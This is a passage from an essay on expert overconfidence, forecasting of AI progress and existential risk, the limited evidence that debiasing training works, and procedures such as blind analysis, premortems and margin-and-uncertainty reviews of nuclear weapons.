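Joshua Klayman and colleagues (1999) drew their questions at random and found only slight overconfidence when people chose between two answers. But when people gave ranges that they were supposed to be 90 per cent certain of, fewer than half contained the truth. Estimates of a bomb's yield or an embankment's strength are ranges of this kind, so Gigerenzer's objection does not explain the most relevant part of the evidence.

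His defence of rules of thumb also depends on a familiar environment. Someone who assumes the city they have heard of is the larger of two will usually be right, because famous cities tend to be large. A researcher on a one-shot problem may have no reason to think the usual clues still work in the conditions that matter.

Some of the basic findings have replicated well. In the first *Many Labs* project, published in 2014, psychologists repeated 13 experiments with more than 6,000 people in 36 groups. Anchoring was even stronger than in the original experiments. Describing the same outcomes as gains or as losses still changed people's choices, though less than it had originally. Two experiments on priming, in which a subtle cue is supposed to change people's attitudes, did not replicate.

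Other findings deserve less confidence. In his survey, Yudkowsky cites a supermarket experiment as evidence that anchoring works outside the laboratory. Customers bought more soup when a sign limited them to 12 cans. Cornell University later found that Brian Wansink, who led the experiment, had committed academic misconduct in his research, including misreporting data.

Kahneman admitted in 2017 that he had put too much faith in priming studies with samples that were too small. His first experiment with Amos Tversky, almost 50 years earlier, had shown that even people who write statistics textbooks choose samples that are too small when they rely on intuition.

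### Political forecasts

Forecasts of real events avoid some of Gigerenzer's objections, because researchers can't select questions for their surprising answers when nobody knows the answers yet. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions about politics and economics from nearly 300 experts over about 20 years, and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). About 15 per cent of the events the experts called impossible happened, and roughly a quarter of those they called certain did not. Their long-term political forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers.

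Kahneman and Klein blame experts' poor predictions more on the subject matter than on the experts. They argue that the twentieth century would have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but that nobody could have predicted how. On this view, less biased experts would have predicted events no better, though they would have called fewer of them certain or impossible.

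Tetlock did find that experts who drew on many ideas forecast better than those who explained everything with one big theory. This gives the individual standard some support, though simple statistical rules beat even the better group.

### Forecasts of catastrophe

Experts on human extinction face an even harder task than Tetlock's, since nobody can ever score a forecast that the species will end. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies ways to improve predictions, brought together 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts in subjects such as AI and nuclear weapons. Others were superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate on questions about the next year or two. The Forecasting Research Institute (2023), in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, gave the typical forecasts for the period up to 2100:

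| Event by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median expert |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (at least a tenth of humanity dies within five years) | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

In the study described in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), participants argued for four months and could earn money by persuading others, but few changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, because there was little risk that events would embarrass them. They point out that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried other people were.

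This is plausible, but the pattern could also arise without bias. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only once it is much more capable should make ordinary short-term forecasts and alarming long-term ones. Participants may also have had reasons other than bias to keep their views. One recalled afterwards that feedback usually took more than a week to arrive, and that other people's notes took effort to read and often seemed hastily written.

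The experts were not a random sample of their professions. About 42 per cent had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, and many members of that movement worry about extinction. Roughly half of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The gap between the groups may therefore partly reflect who joined and who stayed.

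A separate survey of college graduates shows how much such estimates can depend on the way the question is asked. When the institute asked for a percentage, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent. It then asked similar people to complete the phrase "1 in X", after showing them examples that included the chance of dying from lightning. The median fell to one in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. Tournament participants had thought about the subject for longer and were more used to probabilities, so the wording probably influenced them less, but the institute had not tested this.

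By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* finds almost no relationship between people's accuracy on these questions and their views about extinction. Experts and superforecasters were also about equally accurate. So far, a good record on short-term questions doesn't help us decide whose long-term warnings or reassurances to trust.

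Individual forecasters also failed to beat the simple rules of always predicting no change or always predicting that the current trend would continue. Those rules do well when most questions concern slow trends and rare events that do not occur. But a rule that predicts no change will miss every unprecedented catastrophe, so this kind of accuracy is little reason to trust a forecast on a one-shot problem.

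### Forecasts of AI progress

AI is one subject on which the tournament's forecasters did find out that they had been wrong. Both groups gave low probabilities to what AI systems went on to achieve, and the superforecasters gave the lowest:

| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
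| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These forecasters were too pessimistic about some technologies and too optimistic about others. For example, they expected machines to be removing at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air by 2024 as they were, and hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it turned out to be. Shifting all their forecasts in the same direction would therefore not have corrected them all.

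Forecasters continued to underestimate AI. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts and superforecasters how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year, measuring length by the time a human expert would need. The median answers were 3.4 and 3.5 hours (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the research group METR reported that a model from the AI company Anthropic had managed 3.1 hours.

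The same panel gave an 80 per cent chance that most of its members would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The institute defined this as an affordable system that outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work. Assuming that agreement comes, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Their record on nearer questions suggests that these dates may be too late, but not by how much.

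Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and its risks, scored a wider range of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that superforecasters and the public had greatly underestimated progress over the previous 18 months, and that AI experts had done better but had still underestimated it. Todd himself had predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 per cent by September.

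Forecasts about unsolved mathematics were further off. In December 2024, a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a problem of the kind on the Millennium Prize list, a set of famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of them in September 2026. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed experts who were less sceptical. Their median forecast was a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. A single early success does not show that this forecast was badly calibrated.

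Todd's many examples are also less independent than they look. He says that in early 2025 nobody knew whether a recent acceleration in AI would last, and his forecasts often assumed something halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, so many forecasts were wrong at once. But the tournament's forecasters had made errors in the same direction since 2022, so one year of bad luck doesn't fully explain them. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth.

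The leaders of AI companies had the most obvious motive to exaggerate, yet Todd found that they were only slightly too optimistic. They may have been biased but still come close, either because they could see unpublished results or because progress happened to match their hopes. A motive for bias is a reason to check a forecast, but it does not show that it is wrong.

Todd noticed his own mistakes within months, and by his account his forecasts became more accurate after the end of 2025. Forecasters can learn about the speed of AI progress this way because new results arrive all the time. They get no such feedback on whether a more capable system would cause a catastrophe. The tournament found no sign that forecasters who were accurate on resolved questions held any particular view on the risk of catastrophe.

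## Can people be trained to be less biased?

Researchers working on one-shot problems can't learn from daily results as weather forecasters do, but they can practise on other questions and hope that the skill carries over. Psychologists have tried to teach better judgement since the 1960s, at first with little success. They have often measured how much people improve during a course, but much less often whether the improvement lasts or helps with unfamiliar problems.

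### Considering the opposite

Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested one of the simplest methods in 1984. They gave students with strong views on the death penalty two studies to read, one suggesting it deterred murder and one suggesting it did not. Students normally found fault with the study they disagreed with and came away surer of their original opinion. Asking them to be as objective as a judge or juror made no difference. The researchers told another group to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have rated a study the same way if its results had supported the other side. These students judged the two studies much more evenly and did not become more extreme.

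The appeal to fairness probably failed because the students already thought they were being fair, whereas imagining the opposite result gave them something specific to do. A physicist reviewing a safety report could do the same by asking whether a convenient approximation would still look acceptable if it had made the danger seem larger. But the students received the instruction just before they started reading, so the experiment did not test whether people remember to ask the question unprompted months later.

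### Practice with a score

People can also practise calibration by saying how sure they are of an answer, finding out whether it was right and trying again. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa tried this with some of the students whose 98 per cent ranges so often missed the truth. On the first set of questions, 34 per cent of the true values fell outside the ranges. After seeing their results, the students answered a second set, and the figure fell to 19 per cent, still well above the target of 2 per cent.

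More practice may add little. In a study published in 1980, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff trained volunteers to estimate probabilities in as many as 11 sessions, with detailed feedback after each. Almost all of the improvement came between the first session and the second. The skill carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others.

Trainers often grade such practice with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 90 per cent to something that happens scores 0.01, and one who gives 90 per cent to something that doesn't scores 0.81. The score rewards honesty, because if an event has probability p and someone states q instead, their expected score gets worse by

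(p − q)²

This formula also gives only a tiny penalty for underestimating a small risk tenfold, a mistake that could be fatal on a one-shot problem. People who say 90 per cent about things that happen 70 per cent of the time lose 0.04 points per question on average. People who say one in 1,000 about things that happen one time in 100 lose only about 0.00008, roughly 500 times less. A logarithmic score penalises that mistake more heavily, but a learner would still have to answer about a hundred such questions, on average, before one of the unlikely events happened and exposed the error.

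### Games and videos

Carey Morewedge and colleagues got larger effects from a single session. In two experiments reported in *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), people either watched an instructional video or played a computer game about biases that matter in intelligence analysis, such as confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already thinks. Players made judgements that tended to bring out each bias, then received explanations of their mistakes and more practice. The game reduced scores on tests of bias by at least 32 per cent immediately and by at least 24 per cent two months or more later. The video reduced them by at least 19 per cent both times.

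Trained people may recognise a test of bias, so Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) tried to measure the effect of training without anyone noticing. They gave the game to 290 graduate students on professional courses. As ordinary coursework, the students also had to decide whether a racing team should enter a race in cold weather. The case is a disguised version of the Challenger launch, and students who look only at the races with engine failures miss the link with temperature. Those who had already played the game were 29 per cent less likely to choose to race, the inferior option. The course timetable rather than random assignment determined who trained first, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

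*Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) tested analysts at a conference who estimate the chances of floods, nuclear accidents and pandemics for a European government. Of all the people in these experiments, they are probably the closest to one-shot problems. The 56 who completed the tests were more than half of the country's national risk analysts. They heard a 15-minute lecture on biases and then worked through the racing case together. Their confirmation bias fell afterwards, by about as much as that of master's students who had the same training.

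Even so, the analysts gave biased answers to more than a third of the questions in every test, including those after training. Everyone received the training, and both groups took the second test in the same session, so some of the improvement could have come from taking a similar test twice. Almost half of the analysts already knew something about cognitive biases, but this had no significant effect on participants' starting scores. Participants still thought they were less biased than other people after the training, and those who became more modest about this were no more likely to have reduced their confirmation bias.

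### What the whole literature shows

Training looks less effective in a review of many trials than in the best-known experiments. Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, found 54 randomised trials with nearly 11,000 students. The average effect was 0.26 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.14 to 0.39. At that size, the average trained student would do better than about 60 per cent of untrained students, compared with 50 per cent if training had no effect. All the trials had a high or unclear risk of misleading results because of how researchers had designed or reported them, and journals may have published too few of the trials in which training failed.

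*Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, an essay by two of the reviewers, reports that games worked better than lectures and that overconfidence responded well to training with good feedback, but that confirmation bias was "almost impossible to budge". The last finding conflicts with the results from the racing case and the risk analysts. The game may be better than most lessons. The successful tests came largely from one group of researchers and their collaborators, so an independent team should repeat them before anyone relies on them.

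Few researchers have checked whether the effects of training last. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, searched for studies that tested people at least two weeks after training or on a different kind of task, and found only 12 that were good enough. All 12 measured whether the effect lasted, but just one measured whether it carried over to other tasks and contexts. They concluded there was not enough evidence to expect training to help much with real-life decisions.

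*A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention* reports a more encouraging result. The training taught high-school students to avoid seeing causes where there are none, such as crediting a useless medicine for a recovery that would have happened anyway. Six months later, it still had an effect on a task with a different story and set-up. But the two tasks had the same underlying structure, since both required students to judge whether one thing made another more likely. A researcher working on a one-shot problem may not know which familiar problem it resembles, if any.

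### An hour of training for forecasters

Forecasting tournaments provide the best evidence that training can improve predictions of real events. An American intelligence research agency ran a series of them between 2011 and 2015, in which thousands of volunteers forecast events such as elections and wars. Barbara Mellers and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned some of the volunteers to a course that took less than an hour. It taught them to start from how often similar events had happened before, to average several estimates, and to watch for common biases. Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) compared trained and untrained forecasters over four years and found that the course improved Brier scores, a measure of forecasting accuracy, by 6 to 11 per cent each year.

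That is a good result for an hour of training, and the forecasters kept the benefit for months on questions the course had not covered. In absolute terms the gain was small. It would reduce an average Brier score of 0.20 to between 0.18 and 0.19. The forecasters also kept receiving scores as their questions resolved, which may have helped them remember the lessons. Researchers on one-shot problems would not get such scores on their most important questions.

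Knowing the method doesn't guarantee that people will act on its results. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Daniel Kahneman recalls a team he assembled to write a school textbook on judgement. The members privately guessed that it would take them between about one and a half and two and a half years. Kahneman then asked a curriculum expert on the team how similar groups had done. The expert realised that about 40 per cent had never finished and the rest had taken at least seven years. After a few minutes' discussion the team carried on as before, and the book took eight years.

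### The Center for Applied Rationality

Most debiasing experiments involve students with no particular problem to solve. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit that grew out of the community around Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays, has tried to train people who might work on a one-shot problem. In 2016 CFAR announced that it would concentrate on AI safety because it believed "our collective epistemology" was holding the work back more than a shortage of supporters was. If that was true, improving how a few hundred people think might have helped more than persuading thousands of others to care.

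A CFAR workshop is a four-and-a-half-day retreat for about 25 guests, and roughly 1,900 people have attended a programme of at least that length. Guests list problems in their lives and apply the workshop's techniques to them. One technique is to imagine that a plan has failed and notice how surprised you feel. If you are not surprised, you ask what probably went wrong and change the plan. Another is to decide in advance what you will do when a particular event happens.

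CFAR's own evaluation, *2015 Longitudinal Study* (Keys, 2015), compared people's survey answers from a week before a workshop with their answers about a year later. Of the 196 people who filled in the first survey, 135 answered the second. They reported being happier, being more satisfied with their work and planning projects more effectively. The improvement in planning was the largest, at 0.45 standard deviations. However, the study had no control group, and Keys points out that a workshop that teaches people to plan for obstacles may also make them more likely to report doing so.

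The survey found no sign that the participants had become less biased. It tested four kinds of reasoning error, giving each question to half of the people before the workshop and to the other half afterwards so that nobody would answer the same one twice. The participants showed no clear bias on calibration, anchoring or the influence of wording, even at the start. In the fourth question, Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at unmarried George, and if she isn't, married Jack is looking at her. Many people think it is impossible to tell without knowing whether Anne is married. Before the workshop 34 per cent answered correctly, and afterwards 43 per cent did, a difference that could easily be chance.

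Keys concluded that the study was too small to show much about bias. With about 60 people in each half, it could reliably detect only effects of at least half a standard deviation, twice the average that Swaryandini and colleagues later found. Detecting an average effect would have taken about 460 people. In a small randomised trial in 2012, CFAR had also tried to score people's reasoning in interviews on intellectual topics, but it dropped the measure because the scores were unreliable. CFAR therefore has some evidence that its guests felt and worked better, but almost none about the quality it treated as the bottleneck in its 2016 announcement.

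CFAR (2025) says it was active from 2012 to 2020, then quiet until it resumed workshops in mid-2025. About two thirds of the material is unchanged. In *What's going on at CFAR?*, Salamon (2025), the co-founder who now leads it, no longer presents the workshops as a way to reduce the risk from AI, and acknowledges that nobody has tested most of the content in randomised trials. She thinks CFAR used to claim more authority on how to think than it had earned, and wants participants to keep only the habits they can see working for themselves. This advice is sensible for habits with visible results, but less helpful to people whose reasoning will not show any result until it is too late.

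### Planning a puzzle before making a move

Raymond Arnold, who helps to run the forum LessWrong and writes there as Raemon, has tried to create practice for these cases. He uses a video game called Baba Is You, in which the rules of each level are words on the board that the player can push around. People normally solve levels by experimenting, but *Exercise: Planmaking, Surprise Anticipation, and “Baba is You”* tells players to study a new level without touching the controls and write out a complete solution. They give each step a probability of working, list how it might surprise them, and revise the plan if a surprise looks more likely than what they expected. They then carry out the plan. If it fails, they can make two more serious attempts, and at the end they spend ten minutes on what they could have done better.

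*Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and “Cope”* reports some early results. Three junior AI alignment researchers each decided that a level was impossible unless some doubtful assumption about the rules was true, and gave that assumption about a 70 per cent chance of being true. All three were wrong. Each chose a new assumption, gave it about 70 per cent and was wrong again, then did the same a third time. If nine independent claims each really had a 70 per cent chance of being true, all nine would fail about one time in 50,000. A later group that included more experienced people did better. One member solved a level at the first attempt, and another failed but had given a suitably low estimate.

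The researchers' reasoning made some sense in a game. The designer guarantees that each level has a solution, so if only one assumption would make a level solvable, that assumption must be true. The players went wrong by thinking they had ruled out every alternative. The same reasoning is much more dangerous in research, because nobody has guaranteed that a problem can be solved. A team that says "this must work, or we have no hope" has given a reason to try the plan but no evidence that it will succeed.

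Three people and a few puzzles cannot show how common the mistake is, and the levels were deliberately hard. No one has shown that practice at the game improves research. When Arnold published the exercise, he had tried it on about six people, including himself, and did not know whether the skill would carry over to the subjects he cared about. He became good at a calibration quiz within a couple of hours, but that skill did not transfer well when he began making predictions about things that mattered to him.

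Studies of other kinds of mental practice give more reason for doubt. Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet (2017) reviewed experiments on whether chess lessons, music lessons and memory exercises make people better at unrelated tasks. The benefits were small, and they almost disappeared in the better experiments, which gave the comparison group another activity. Some people who tried Arnold's exercise also found it artificial, because a researcher would always play around with a problem before planning a solution. That is true of most research, but the objection is weaker when playing around could be fatal.

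Another worry is that the practice could teach people to trust a misleading feeling. In *Skills from a year of Purposeful Rationality Practice*, Raemon (2024) writes that people who don't clearly understand a game level tend to try unlikely solutions, whereas the true solution often feels crisp and inevitable. One reader agreed, saying the right solution was obvious even before trying it. Another countered with an experiment by Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues, in which 300 people rated whether statements were true. They rated a statement as truer when they had just solved an anagram that came with it, even if the statement was false. The effect was strongest in people who had felt a flash of insight. A player whose insight is wrong finds out when the solution fails in the game, but a researcher on a one-shot problem would not find out in time.

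Researchers could test transfer directly by randomly assigning some people to practise on puzzles and others to spend the same hours on their usual work, then comparing both groups' predictions in a field new to all of them. Arnold considers such a trial the right aim but expensive. In the meantime, he records predictions about his own decisions to see whether the practice is helping. He argues that some time spent on problems with clear answers is likely to be better than none, which is plausible, but a researcher still would not know how much to trust the result.

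### Where is the track record?

If training made people much more rational, it should presumably also make them more successful. In *Extreme Rationality: It's Not That Great* (2009), Scott Alexander accepted that ordinary good sense is useful and that studying rationality had given him greater clarity of mind. But he found little sign that advanced techniques made people more successful, and guessed that the correlation between such techniques and success was closer to 0.1 than to 1. A correlation of 0.1 would account for only 1 per cent of the variation in people's success.

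One possible reply is that success in ordinary life is the wrong measure of formal training in rationality. A shop owner with poor judgement finds out when the shop loses money, so the training adds little. It should help most where people don't get that kind of feedback. But that would be very hard to check, because nobody can observe the benefit there.

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why he would not recommend the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had helped to found to work on the dangers of AI. He thought that its supporters often implied they were more rational than other people, and he saw no compelling evidence that they were. He would have expected such people to have impressive achievements in areas where others could judge their work. He also noted that the institute was about to spin off a group, which became CFAR, to train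 the public in rationality.

Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute at the time, accepted many of Karnofsky's complaints about its management. In 2016, Karnofsky wrote that he had changed his mind about AI and now considered its risks far more important. The institute therefore deserves some credit for taking the subject seriously early. However, a group can be right about one large question through luck or good information, and one success is weak evidence of how often its other untested conclusions are correct.

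A useful record would consist of predictions written down in advance and scored. About 50 predictions made with 95 per cent confidence would usually be enough to distinguish someone who is right 95 per cent of the time from someone who is right only 85 per cent of the time. Researchers who refuse to compile such a record are asking others to take their judgement on trust. But a good record would establish reliability only on the kinds of questions that get answered, and in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, accuracy on such questions was almost unrelated to people's views on extinction.

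### When the teacher has a cause

CFAR's supporters disagreed about its 2016 decision to focus on AI safety. One donor objected that staff who worked and socialised almost entirely with people worried about AI would be tempted to discover and teach only the ways of thinking that supported that worry. This would be hard to notice because no public measurement shows whether the risk from AI has fallen, whereas anyone can look up the average global temperature. People who shared the cause replied that they could plan better together if everyone knew the others were committed to it. CFAR promised to give people all the information they would want, including anything that might lead them to what its staff considered the wrong conclusion.

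Salamon's account of those years partly supports the critics. She was frightened about AI all the time, and paid most attention to guests who might do technical safety work, donate money or spread the community's ideas. Most of CFAR's donations came from people concerned about AI, largely because CFAR recruited for organisations in the field. She now thinks this narrowed both her interest in people and the culture of former guests.

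This does not show that the techniques were slanted. Picturing how a plan might fail is as useful to someone who thinks AI is safe as to someone who doesn't. But the choice of guests could still have distorted CFAR's view of what worked. Teachers who mainly notice the students who join their cause can easily mistake agreement for better reasoning. They could guard against this by scoring students on questions unrelated to the cause, or by having people who reject the cause help design the course.

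### The size of the gap

In the invented example of a field without experiments, researchers needed a twelvefold reduction in their initial errors, a fall of about 92 per cent. None of the training methods has come close to this:

| Training | What fell | By how much | Equivalent reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on 98 per cent ranges | Answers outside the range | From 34% to 19% | 1.8-fold |
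| Computer game, tested at once | Scores on tests of bias | At least 32% | At least 1.5-fold |
| Computer game, two months or more later | Scores on tests of bias | At least 24% | At least 1.3-fold |
| Computer game, racing case | Choices of the inferior option | 29% | 1.4-fold |
| Hour-long forecasting course | Brier scores | 6% to 11% | About 1.1-fold |

These numbers measure different things, and none measures the share of a researcher's conclusions that turn out to be wrong. They are also among the better results. If a researcher received the feedback on ranges, played the game and took the forecasting course, and each reduced their research errors by its full amount without overlapping with the others, their errors would fall about threefold (1.8 × 1.5 × 1.1). Even under these very generous assumptions, a field could manage only if its other checks already caught roughly three quarters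 of all mistakes.

The comparison may slightly understate what training can do, because most of the experiments lasted a few hours. Nobody has randomly assigned people to five years of daily practice at judging hard questions, which might work better. But Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's volunteers stopped improving almost at once, even though they had prompt feedback on every answer. A one-hour course takes so little time that any institute working on a one-shot problem could reasonably give one to all its staff, but it would have no grounds for relaxing its other checks afterwards.

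## Which procedures catch errors when no test is possible?

Training makes people a little less biased at best, but a procedure can keep bias out of their conclusions even if they remain just as biased. Courts, for example, bar judges from hearing relatives' cases rather than trying to make them less loyal to their families. Researchers have invented several procedures of this kind, and American weapons scientists have relied on some of them since the United States stopped nuclear test explosions in 1992.

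### Hiding the answer from the analyst

Physicists who measured the speed of light in the 1930s may have looked harder for mistakes when a result seemed wrong than when it seemed right. Blind analysis prevents this by hiding the result until the analysis is final. For example, a computer might add a secret number to the measurements. The analysts can still throw out faulty readings, correct for the temperature of the equipment and debug their programs, but they can't tell whether any of these steps brings them closer to the accepted figure. Once they have settled on an analysis, they remove the secret number and publish the result. Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair* points out that the method needs at least two parties, because whoever disguises the data cannot also analyse it.

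Physicists sometimes test their methods by planting false results. In September 2010 a few members of the LIGO project, which looks for gravitational waves, secretly added a fake signal to its detectors. Their colleagues found it, spent months checking it and drafted a paper before learning in March 2011 that it was not real. LIGO had not yet detected a genuine wave, so the fake signal gave it a way to test whether the team would recognise one.

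The psychologist MacCoun and the physicist Perlmutter (2015) urged more sciences to adopt blind analysis, in which researchers analyze disguised data, but wrote that researchers still had to test how well it worked. In a trial published in 2023, Alexandra Sarafoglou and colleagues gave 120 teams the same data about religion and well-being. Teams that worked on disguised data departed from their plans less often than teams that had only registered a plan in advance. The trial could not show which teams' answers were closer to the truth.

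Honest analysts can also disagree widely. Raphael Silberzahn and Eric Uhlmann asked 29 teams to use the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found a statistically significant link and nine did not. The estimates ranged from a slight tendency in the opposite direction to a very strong effect, because the teams chose different methods and variables. Blinding would not have removed those differences, but the spread of answers was useful because it showed how much any single team's conclusion depended on its choices.

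Blinding is harder on a one-shot problem, because everyone usually knows which conclusion is welcome. The physicists who assessed the safety of the Large Hadron Collider could not have avoided knowing that CERN hoped they would find it safe. But they could have blinded part of the analysis. If a colleague had multiplied one of the inputs by a secret factor, they would not have known whether a convenient approximation was moving the risk above or below an acceptable level.

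### Listing the ways to be wrong

Blind analysis works on a calculation that somebody has already decided to do, while a premortem is meant to find what the calculation leaves out. Gary Klein, who studied the firefighters, described it in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2007. The leader tells the team to imagine that its plan has failed completely. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure, then they take turns reading them out until the list is complete. The exercise is supposed to counter overconfidence, and it also lets people voice doubts that would otherwise seem disloyal.

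In an experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington (1989), people gave more reasons for an event when they were told to treat it as certain. Klein cited the experiment as evidence that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 per cent better at correctly identifying the reasons for it, but it did not test whether the reasons were correct. In a 2010 study by Klein and colleagues, 178 students judged a university's plan for a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than other exercises did, such as listing its strengths and weaknesses, but that is an improvement only if they had been too confident.

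A premortem is an easy way to start a search for errors, but it provides no evidence about which fears are justified. A premortem on Mars Observer might have produced something like the investigators' list of 60 possible failures, and the engineers would still have had to decide which of them to investigate.

Intelligence agencies have a more elaborate method for weighing rival explanations, called the analysis of competing hypotheses. Richards Heuer, who worked for the CIA, devised it to stop analysts from settling on a favourite explanation and collecting evidence for it. Analysts draw a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, mark whether the evidence fits each hypothesis, and favour the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

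Controlled tests of Heuer's method have been disappointing. David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami (2018) asked 50 intelligence analysts to judge which of four tribes a person belonged to. The clues came with statistics, so the researchers could calculate the right probabilities. Half of the analysts had just learned the method and used it. They were slightly less accurate than the others.

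One possible reason is that the table records whether evidence fits a hypothesis but not how strongly it favours one over another. A clue that is 90 per cent likely under one hypothesis and 45 per cent likely under its rival fits both fairly well, but it should double the odds in favour of the first. The researchers had more success adjusting the analysts' probabilities afterwards. They made each analyst's probabilities obey basic rules, such as adding up to 100 per cent, and then averaged them across analysts. This cut the average error by 61 per cent.

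### Working with an opponent

Someone who already disagrees with a conclusion can imagine that it is wrong without an exercise. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents agree beforehand on a test that could settle their dispute and run it together, usually with a neutral arbiter. This makes it harder for either side to explain away an unwelcome result.

Daniel Kahneman tried this with Ralph Hertwig, a colleague of Gerd Gigerenzer, to settle part of the argument about Linda the bank teller. Barbara Mellers was the arbiter, and they published the results in 2001. Hertwig had predicted that asking about numbers of women instead of probabilities would remove the error. That change didn't remove it by itself, but the error disappeared when they both used Hertwig's clearer wording and left out some unrelated questions. The two men still interpreted the results differently, but they agreed on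 what happened, which is more than researchers usually achieve by exchanging critical articles.

Adversarial collaboration is weaker when no available test would settle the dispute. In a study reported in 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. After weeks of discussion, the typical estimates were 20 per cent in the worried group and 0.12 per cent in the sceptical one, close to where they had started. The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and could narrow the gap, but found none they expected to narrow it much. They did come to understand each other's reasons better. On a one-shot problem, adversarial collaboration may do little more than locate the disagreement, although a project's managers could then spend their money on examining the assumption that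 matters most.

### Giving more weight to experts with a good record

If experts can't agree, someone has to combine their opinions. The mathematician Roger Cooke described a method for this in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), and governments have since used it for risks such as volcanoes and nuclear accidents. The organisers mix the questions they care about with perhaps ten others from the same field whose answers they know. Each expert answers every question with a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value nine times in ten.

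An expert whose ranges miss five of the ten known answers gets almost no weight, because a well-calibrated expert would do that badly only about one time in 600. Among the experts who pass this test, those with narrower ranges get more weight. This limits the influence of overconfident experts without having to correct their overconfidence.

Colson and Cooke (2017) checked the method on 33 past studies. They used some of the known answers to weight the experts and the rest to score the result. The weighted combination scored better than a plain average of the experts in 26 of the studies. But that score rewards narrow ranges as well as accurate ones, and on accuracy alone the plain average did better. For someone deciding whether a dam is safe, a range that is too narrow is worse than one that is too wide, so the plain average may be the better choice.

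The questions with known answers must also resemble those without. A geologist who is well calibrated about next year's groundwater may not be well calibrated about groundwater 5,000 years from now. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, people's accuracy on the questions with known answers was almost unrelated to their forecasts of extinction, so weighting forecasters by accuracy would have changed the combined forecast little.

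### Nuclear weapons without nuclear explosions

The United States now relies on procedures instead of nuclear tests to check the weapons in its stockpile. *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015), a National Academies report, describes a nuclear test as in some sense the ultimate "peer review" of a weapon's design. Every year the directors of the three weapons laboratories write to the energy secretary to say whether the weapons are still safe and reliable, and whether the country needs to resume testing.

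Since 2001 the laboratories have organised much of this work around the *quantification of margins and uncertainties*. *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)* (Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues, 2005), a review for JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, explains the method with a petrol engine. The fuel ignites only if the spark's energy reaches a threshold. A stronger spark makes almost no difference, but with one just below the threshold the engine does not run. A nuclear weapon has to pass a series of such thresholds. For example, its first stage must release enough energy to set off the second.

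The laboratories compare two numbers at each threshold. The margin, M, is the best estimate of what the weapon will deliver minus the best estimate of what it needs. The uncertainty, U, is the sum of the possible errors in the two estimates. If a stage should deliver 10 units of energy and needs 6, and each figure could be wrong by 1, then M is 4, U is 2 and the ratio M/U is 2. Eardley and colleagues reported ratios between 2 and 10 for most of the possible failures the laboratories had studied. One component had an unsatisfactory ratio, and its designers changed it.

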